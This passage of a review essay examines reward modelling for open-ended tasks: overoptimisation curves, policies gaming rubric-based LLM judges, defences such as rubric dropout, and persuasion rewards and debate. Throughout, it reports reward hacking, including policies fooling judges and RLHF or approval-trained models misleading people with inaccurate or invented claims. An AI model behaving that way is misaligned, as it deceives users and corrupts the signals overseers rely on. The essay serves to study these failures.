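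Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, d(a − b ln d), which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the original for the same gain, so d is not comparable between the two methods. Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect, since gold scores peaked at almost the same d for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

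*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model. Correcting for length in that training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so a policy can exploit features other than length.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

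Random errors in the score can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality 1 point above average. Noise accounts for the other point, but expected quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues prove that it rises however large the noise is.

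They think the main cause is that optimisation takes the policy outside the range of text the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. With a larger b, the score stops tracking quality sooner.

LLM judges have their own biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as optimisation that increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls. Its examples of bias are wordiness, flattery and self-certification, which resembles the over-explanation that Jia and colleagues saw in *Writing-Zero*.

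Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's labels as the truth, so their experiment does not measure any harm from human raters' mistakes.

### How policies game a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One LLM judge supplied the reward, and three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses for comparison.

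Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The training judge's mistakes followed a few patterns. It credited a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, treated an implied claim as stated, or accepted text on the right topic in place of the precise point. If a judge of the high-street essays gives full credit to one that answers only the objection about deliveries, the policy gains no extra reward for mentioning disabled drivers. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

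Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

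About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded things a response should contain, and only about 9% covered errors and things to avoid. Adding material therefore nearly always raised the score. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance, so this imbalance is a likely cause but not a proven one.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the policy's score for coverage rose by five points, while its score for appropriateness, which the training reward left out, fell by 28. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same model family as the training judge found a smaller loss, which is a reason to test a policy with a judge from a different family.

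In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions not used in training, and both GPT-4o-mini and an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses. The table includes their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Experiment | Training judge's score | Independent score | Independent score peaks |
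|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Rises until about the end | Peaks at 0.293 on HealthBench, then loses a quarter of its gain | Step 200 |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Rises to 72% | Peaks at 31.2%, then falls to about 28% | About step 240 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Keeps rising | Peaks at 67.5%, then falls to about 46% | About step 200 |

The gap between two judges could exist without gaming, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The late responses also looked gamed, because they were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all those on the science questions ran to the length limit.

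Policies can also learn to fool judges that write out their reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), these judges trained better policies than judges without reasoning, as measured by a separate gold-standard judge. But with enough training, a policy built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled the much stronger gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Some of the policies' apparent improvement may come from fooling the gold-standard judge in the same way.

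### Changing the criteria during training

Those rubric experiments are mostly about factual answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) trains a model to write short fiction and changes the score during training to try to make it harder to game. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, so the method needs no stronger model and no new human labels. It assumes that a model can often recognise the better of two stories even if it can't reliably write one that good.

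The method works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair of stories on a single criterion, such as plot. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. After every 100 steps, the researchers add a new criterion. The newest one gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

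If a story beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion but only two of the seven on each earlier one, its reward is ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 2/7, or 0.57. The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. The models kept improving on their criterion for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-5.2, levelled off early at 55% to 65%. With changing criteria, it was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. The *Rubric Curriculum RL* abstract describes the baselines as plateauing or collapsing within a few hundred steps.

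Three professional annotators also judged the final policy. Each compared 500 pairs of stories, in random order, and they preferred the trained policy's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. They would have agreed on only about 38% if each had picked the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time regardless of the text, so they were responding to differences between the stories. They did not compare the method with fixed-rubric training, and the evidence that it outperforms fixed-rubric training comes from judgments by language models.

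Other versions of the training show which parts of the method matter. The percentages are win rates against the original model on two sets of creative writing prompts, judged by GPT-5.2.

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each story scored separately | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Random criteria left out, each story scored separately | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Changing criteria, each story scored separately | 55.7% | 61.4% |
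| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Changing criteria, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Most of the improvement on these measures comes from comparing stories in pairs. Changing the criteria adds one to four points when combined with pairwise comparison, and almost nothing without it. A FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, so a difference of four points could easily be chance. But changing the criteria did help keep the policy's output varied, which may have allowed the longer training.

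On medical questions the pattern reversed, and changing the criteria gave most of the gain even without paired comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score a single answer on a medical criterion because the criterion is definite, such as whether the answer lists side effects. A criterion such as a clear plot is more subjective, so the judge does better with two stories to compare.

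Other judges favoured the trained policy less than GPT-5.2 did. On Creative Writing v3, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained policy in 59.2% of comparisons, but when it scored the stories against a rubric, it gave the trained policy 40.0 points and the original model 40.8.

### Nonsense that GPT models rate highly

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026 in The Star, describes a test of how easily literary-sounding words can fool a model acting as a judge. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models many times to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

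The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One, which the models rated highly, begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends with photons whispering prayers. Heilig found that OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, then the newest, consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. When he added nonsense to an argument, the models' evaluation of the argument also changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

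Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The models could also have picked up the phrases from published discussion of his work. Either way, a judge that recognises particular test phrases may still rate other nonsense highly, so later tests need new phrases.

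The finding is about how these models judge text, and Heilig's explanation for how GPT-5 writes goes beyond it. He thinks GPT-5's training favoured prose that other language models rate highly over prose that people find coherent. He also warns that such effects could pass from one version to the next as companies use models to judge each other's output.

This explanation is plausible, since Llama-3.1-8B did learn to fool stronger judges. But we can't tell from sentence ratings what OpenAI used as a reward or what effect it had. A direct test would train two copies of a policy, one with a judge that scores such prose highly and one with a judge that doesn't, and have people read the results. Work on reward hacking that separates bias from true quality does something similar, by giving a judge known biases and checking whether the policy exploits them.

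Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, was not involved in the research. He told AFP that the effect can bypass a model's rational judgement. He wasn't sure that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots. He was more worried that people could exploit the effect in processes with little human oversight, such as journals that use language models to review submissions.

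Heilig's work had not been peer reviewed when The Star reported on it. People sometimes admire obscure prose too, so we would need human ratings of the same sentences to know how unusual the models' taste is. The result also makes the human comparison in *Rubric Curriculum RL* more valuable, because GPT-5.2, which belongs to the same series as the models Heilig tested, judged most of the paper's automatic comparisons.

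### Why the writing becomes more alike

Optimisation can also narrow a policy's style without making any single response worse. One proposed explanation starts with raters who slightly favour text that feels familiar. Suppose the learned reward is

r = quality + c · ln π_ref(y|x)

where π_ref(y|x) is the probability of the response under the original model, used here as a measure of familiarity. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each original probability by exp(r/β). For responses of equal quality, this gives

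new probability ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β)

An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a story has eight equally good openings. The original model picks the most familiar one 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If c is 0.2, readers prefer the familiar opening to any of the others only about 55% of the time. At β = 0.2 the exponent is 2, and the trained policy picks the familiar opening 56% of the time. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 5, and this rises to 97%. A reader may find nothing wrong with any one story, but after reading a hundred will notice that nearly all of them begin the same way.

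Training runs show a loss of variety. Researchers usually measure it by entropy, which is high when the policy's next token is hard to predict. When Motwani and colleagues trained a policy with a fixed rubric, its entropy fell to 73% of its starting value, it repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained stray words in other languages. With changing criteria and paired comparisons, entropy stayed at 93%. But entropy is only a rough guide to style, because gibberish is also hard to predict.

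Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared about 8 million words and punctuation marks of machine-written text with the same amount of human writing. The number of different four-word sequences was 89% of the total in the human text and 69% in the machine text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the machine text. Massaro also found that a memoir generated with ChatGPT used "as an AI" 110 times, while the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams* almost never repeated a four-word sequence.

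This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't test it, because Massaro did not compare models before and after preference training. The machine text also came from a limited set of prompts, which could have caused some of the repetition.

### Defences during training

The simplest defence is to stop training when true quality peaks. The training score can't show when that is, so the developer needs another signal. Grading by a panel of strong judges works but is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. When it stopped shrinking, the panel's score had usually stopped rising too. In all four main runs,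 the difference reached its lowest point within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

This signal can detect a policy that is fooling the judge, but not a flaw in the rubric. In the runs with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

A KL penalty may offer no benefit beyond that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had the same effect on the gold score, but they warn that this could depend on their training settings. For the story-writing policy, adding the penalty removed nearly all of the gain on FictionBench.

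Fresh labels let the reward model learn about the kind of text that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues worked out the benefit in theory. If k rounds, each with a new reward model, together cover the distance d, the gold score is

d(a − b ln d) + bd ln k

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score in a single round peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and the whole gain is lost by d = 7.4. Two rounds that together reach 7.4 would give a gold score of 2.56. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it. New labels also don't correct the raters' biases. Raters who favour familiar openings will probably favour them again in the next round.

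An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by taking their average or lowest score. If one model overrates a text and the others don't, the policy gains little from exploiting that mistake. But an ensemble doesn't help with mistakes that all its members share. An ensemble of GPT-5 and its successors would probably still have rewarded Heilig's nonsense. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

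Yang and colleagues' own defence, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns reward on only some of the steps.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out half of the criteria (dropout) raised the average independent score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. On medicine, the best scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from it. Each condition had only one training run.

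Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Dropout, which leaves out criteria at random, works less well when several criteria measure the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping or keeping all three together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the independent scores further.

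Dropping criteria at random can't add one that the rubric lacks. If nine-tenths of the rubric's weight rewards adding material, a random half of the criteria usually will too. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair defects in the rubric before training. Developers could combine this with dropout or any of the other defences.

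## Does rewarding persuasion reward good arguments?

Blair left it to experiments to determine how often a persuasive argument is also logical and reasonable. This matters for reward models because persuasiveness is the easiest of these qualities to measure. A researcher can ask people their opinion before and after they read an argument and use the change as a score. There is no equally simple way to measure whether the premises support the conclusion, so someone has to judge that directly.

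### Can models rank arguments as people do?

Earlier datasets mostly recorded something close to persuasiveness. Ocampo and colleagues note that Habernal and Gurevych (2016) and Toledo and colleagues (2019) focused on how convincing an argument was, while Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked whether it could be used unchanged in a speech. Ocampo and colleagues used a collection published by Gienapp and colleagues (2020) that has separate labels for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality.

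Their 12 judges were open models with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. For each pair, a judge could choose argument A, argument B or a tie, and the researchers took the majority verdict from three runs. They tried three prompts: the question alone, the question with three labelled examples, and the question with the taxonomy's detailed criteria. The table shows five of the models, each with the prompt that gave the highest correlation, averaged over the three dimensions.

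| Judge | Linear correlation with human-derived scores | Same verdict as the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.47 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 50.8% |
| Command-R-104B | 0.39 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 49.6% |
| Mistral-22B | −0.05 | 42.7% |
| Always choosing argument A | 0.10 | 46.9% |
| Random choice | −0.02 | 35.8% |

Llama-70B's ranking of the arguments had a Spearman correlation of 0.477 and a Kendall correlation of 0.327 with the crowdworkers' ranking. The Kendall figure means that the model and the crowdworkers put about 66% of pairs in the same order.

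Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B and call this moderate agreement. That figure looks too high. The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Random guessing should therefore score about 0, but the paper gives it 0.29, and gives always choosing A between 0.41 and 0.44. The published label counts allow a check. On logical quality, people chose A, B and a tie in 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of pairs, and Llama-70B did so in 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. Two judges with these habits would agree by chance on

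0.446 × 0.647 + 0.410 × 0.314 + 0.144 × 0.038 = 0.42

of the pairs. The actual agreement was 53%, so kappa is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.19. The other two dimensions give almost the same result.

Only one crowdworker labelled each pair, so the dataset can't show whether two people would agree any better than this. The correlations are more informative because each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, which averages out some of the noise.

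Some models' choices depended little on the arguments. With the bare question, Mistral-22B chose argument B about 90% of the time, whatever the dimension. Adding the detailed criteria didn't reliably help. It raised Llama-70B's correlation from 0.44 to 0.47 but lowered Llama-8B's from 0.26 to 0.06. Newer models may do better. The results may not carry over to essays, because most of these arguments are a few sentences long.

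### One overall impression or three judgements?

Llama-70B's scores had a correlation with the human labels of 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that the three dimensions are equally difficult. But the correlations could also be this similar if the model used one overall score for all three dimensions and the human labels for them overlapped.

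The model chose argument A in 65% of pairs for logic and 52% for rhetoric, so at least one verdict in eight changed. The model may distinguish the two dimensions, or its preference for the first argument may just vary with the prompt. A better test would check whether the model's logic ranking matches the human rhetoric ranking as well as it matches the human logic ranking. If it does, the model is probably giving a general impression. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might rate an argument's logic by its confident phrasing, and their prompts didn't tell the models to ignore the other dimensions.

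People seem to judge an argument's strength somewhat independently of how emotional it is. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) used GPT-4o to make English and German arguments more or less emotional while keeping their content. Five people then compared each version with a different argument for the same side. In over half of cases, changing the emotion didn't change which argument they found more convincing. When it did, more emotion usually made an argument more convincing. Eleven language models showed the same overall pattern but were poor at predicting when emotion would matter to a particular reader.

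A persuasion score from a language model can also rise when an argument gains little new support. When Huber and Niklaus had language models improve student essays and other argumentative texts, the models mainly merged sentences and used longer words, and rarely added a new sentence. Ratings of persuasiveness and coherence rose overall, but language models also gave those ratings, so human readers might not have noticed an improvement.

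To see why separate judgements matter, compare two arguments for a lower speed limit on a town's Mill Road.

- **Plain.** "The council should cut the limit to 20 mph. When it did so on Station Road, which has similar traffic and also has a school, injuries fell from 12 in three years to 5. Buses would take about a minute longer, which is a small cost for fewer injuries."
- **Fluent.** "Every morning on Mill Road, parents hold their children's hands a little tighter. No timetable is worth a child's life. Six towns in our county have already found the courage to lower their limits. It is time we found ours."

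The fluent argument leaves out a premise, namely that the lower limits in those six towns reduced injuries. It also dismisses the objection about buses without saying how long the delay would be. On a scale from 1 to 3, a careful judge might score the two like this:

| Dimension | Plain | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | 3 | 1 |
| Rhetorical | 2 | 3 |
| Dialectical | 3 | 1 |

With equal weights, the plain argument averages 2.7 and the fluent one 1.7. The fluent argument wins only if rhetoric gets more than two-thirds of the total weight, and a reward for persuasion alone gives it all the weight. But a judge might score both arguments 2 for logic and 2 for dialectic, because the fluent one sounds well reasoned and the plain one sounds dull. The fluent argument would then win if rhetoric had any weight, so reweighting the rubric couldn't correct the mistake.

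A policy could fill the gap in the fluent argument by finding out what happened in the six towns, or by claiming without evidence that injuries there fell by 40%. If readers can't check the figure, a reward for persuasion will be about the same either way.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward model for persuasion and measured its effect on accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a language model that tried to persuade them of a given position. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the average difference in final agreement between these people and a control group.

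The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 such conversations to build a reward model that predicts how far the person's opinion will move. In later conversations, they used it at every turn for best-of-N selection among at least 12 candidate replies.

A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of the factual claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

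| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two Llama models, with and without selection by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| The same models, with and without training to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, version of March 2025 against that of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Using the reward model to choose replies raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate, but the gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

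Selection reduced accuracy only slightly, with about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. But choosing from 12 replies is fairly mild optimisation, and training a policy against the same reward could have a larger effect. Persuasion and inaccuracy increased together by much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but whether a reward for persuasion caused this is unknown because OpenAI has not published its training methods for them.

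False claims don't seem to have helped the models persuade people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the total number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, but the number of inaccurate claims didn't once the analysis accounted for the total. Instructing models to present facts and evidence persuaded people more than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's values, but it lowered the share of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

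The average conversation contained 5.6 factual claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. A reward for persuasion can therefore increase the number of falsehoods by favouring more claims, even if it does not favour false claims over true ones.

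### Why the number of claims matters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. They instructed language models to persuade with information but didn't train them to persuade. In written conversations, the models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them.

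The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their advantage over the debaters disappeared. The debaters had also practised against the AI by then.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These percentages are uncertain because they come from only 13 averages, and slowing the models down changed other things besides their claims. But when the analysis included both claims and word count, claims predicted persuasion better.

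This partly supports using persuasion as a reward, because evidence is part of a good argument and these listeners responded to what at least looked like evidence. But they couldn't tell which of it was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the listener's feeling of having learned a lot.

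Persuasive models can be accurate. Some of the models in these experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A reward based only on persuasion doesn't reflect this difference, so the developer has to measure accuracy separately.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reward based on opinions straight after a conversation therefore mostly measures a change that fades. Waiting months for each label would be impractical for training, but developers could follow up with a small sample to check whether immediate scores predict lasting change.

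### Training on an audience's approval

Unlike selection, training changes the persuading model. The model can learn whatever habits win people's approval, and people may approve of convincing mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The policies that learned to fool LLM judges, described in the last section, are a more recent example of the same problem.

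In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the approval of a simulated audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds, who commented on two versions of each text and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the version the majority preferred. In the method shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

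GPT-4o checked texts from before and after training for misleading content. It looked for misrepresentation of the product in the sales pitches and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
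| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but in one example the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

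The absolute changes are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The "188.6% more disinformation" it reports on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains with harms from different models or training methods. On sales, the increase was three or four more misleading pitches among 1,024 products, which could be chance. Llama's social media posts became less misleading while winning more often. The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts, which also had the largest gain in approval.

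The gain in approval carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained one in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. The experiment shows that training for approval can make texts more misleading even when nobody asks for that, but not that it always does. Because the comparison is with untrained models, some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

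### What an opponent changes

In all these experiments, only one side tried to persuade. Debate adds an opponent who argues for the other answer, and this can make persuasive skill useful to the judge. Let t be the advantage that a debater gets from being right, and let s₁ and s₂ be the persuasive skill of the debaters on the true and the false side. On the Bradley-Terry scale,

P(judge picks the true side) = sigmoid(t + s₁ − s₂)

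If t is 0.8 and the debaters are equally skilled, the judge picks the true side 69% of the time. If only the debater on the false side gains 1 point of skill, the rate falls to 45%. If both gain 1 point, it stays at 69%. But more skilled debaters may also be better at exposing mistakes, which makes false answers harder to defend. If this raises t to 1.6, the judge picks the true side 83% of the time.

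In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges found the correct answer more often with a debate than without one, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. This is the strongest evidence that rewarding persuasion can favour the truth, but the setting helped. Each question had a correct answer, both debaters had read the story, and the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine.

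The benefit of debate depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser who had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work.

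Many arguments that a reward model has to score concern questions without an answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured which positions models favoured on subjective questions, then had them debate those questions. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured. The paper takes this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That may be right, but a model's initial position can be mistaken, so the fact that sincere arguments are more persuasive doesn't necessarily mean that true ones are.

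The people in the political conversations could object too, but most probably didn't have the facts to challenge a doubtful claim on the spot. A useful opponent needs those facts. In the Mill Road example, an opponent with the county's accident records could ask whether injuries had fallen in the six towns, and nothing in the fluent argument would answer that. A developer could build this into the reward by having a second model with access to sources reply to each essay before the judge scores it. An opponent without the records might miss the gap, or make up figures that the judge couldn't check either.

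## Can such a score stand in for verification?

Evidence can confirm or refute a verifier's verdict, while a preference score predicts what certain readers would choose. Someone with the county's accident records can prove that a figure in the Mill Road essay is false, but no record could prove that it is dull. The difference between verification and preference scoring matters most when a developer optimises hard against the score.

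### What a pass is worth

A proof checker's verdict depends only on whether the proof is valid, not on who reads it. If the checker makes a mistake, someone can demonstrate it without asking for anyone's opinion. The number of attempts it took to find a proof doesn't affect whether it is valid.

Verifiers in everyday use make mistakes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that compare maths answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was a provable error. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. In the default version of one widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. Another program ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000.

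Random errors of this kind weaken the reward without reversing it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, considers a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Correct responses then earn 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and wrong ones earn the false positive rate, so

average advantage of a correct response = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If a 0-or-1 reward has random errors, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct answers score 0.7 higher on average than incorrect ones, instead of 1 higher, and the policy still learns in the right direction. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a policy can learn to exploit them.

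Verifiers and preference scores therefore differ partly in degree. Many verifiers are language models, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that these tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. But Xin could prove each error and trace its cause. When readers disagree with a preference score, the score may be wrong, or those readers may have different tastes from the people who supplied the labels.

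### Is a judge's verdict a verifiable reward?

Jia and colleagues claim that their judge for *Writing-Zero* turns subjective assessments into "robust, verifiable rewards", and Fein and colleagues call their LitBench reward models verifiers. Verification does happen while the judge is trained, because a program compares each verdict with a stored human label. But the policy then writes new stories that have no labels, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward without further checks. The judge's agreement with some labels on old texts does not verify that a new story is good.

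That agreement was also weak. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised it only from 57.5% to 59.2% on creative writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday copywriting. Voting averages out random variation between the judge's verdicts, but it does not remove a bias that all eight share.

The best argument for the claim is that the training works. The formula above helps explain how, even with such a weak judge. If the judge picks the better of two responses 57.5% of the time and its errors are random, the better response wins 15 percentage points more often than the worse one. Over thousands of comparisons, that difference is enough for the policy to learn from. Training was also more stable than with the scalar reward model, which led the policy to produce gibberish.

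The strongest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' storytelling project at Alibaba, in which the judge was trained partly on screenwriters' choices. Human evaluators compared stories written for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained policy's stories in 72.4% of comparisons with its starting model and the starting model's in 17.5%. They preferred the trained policy's stories in 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini's in 25.4%.

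These results are good evidence that the judge was useful for this kind of story and this amount of training, but its verdict on any one story still isn't verification. Li and colleagues also trained the judge partly on labels from pairs on which several language models agreed, so it may have learned those models' tastes along with the screenwriters'. If training continued, the policy could start producing texts that the judge misjudges, and the readers' verdicts on the earlier stories wouldn't reveal it. The LitBench model, for example, agreed well with stored votes, but its ranking of machine-written stories matched new readers' choices much less often.

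### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose 1% of a policy's essays cite an invented source, and the reward model scores every one of these above every honest essay but ranks all other pairs correctly. About 2% of random pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) contain one honest essay and one with an invented source, so the reward model is 98% accurate and would do very well on a benchmark. But best-of-N returns an essay with an invented source whenever at least one of the N candidates has one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

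| Candidates (N) | Chance that the chosen essay has an invented source |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

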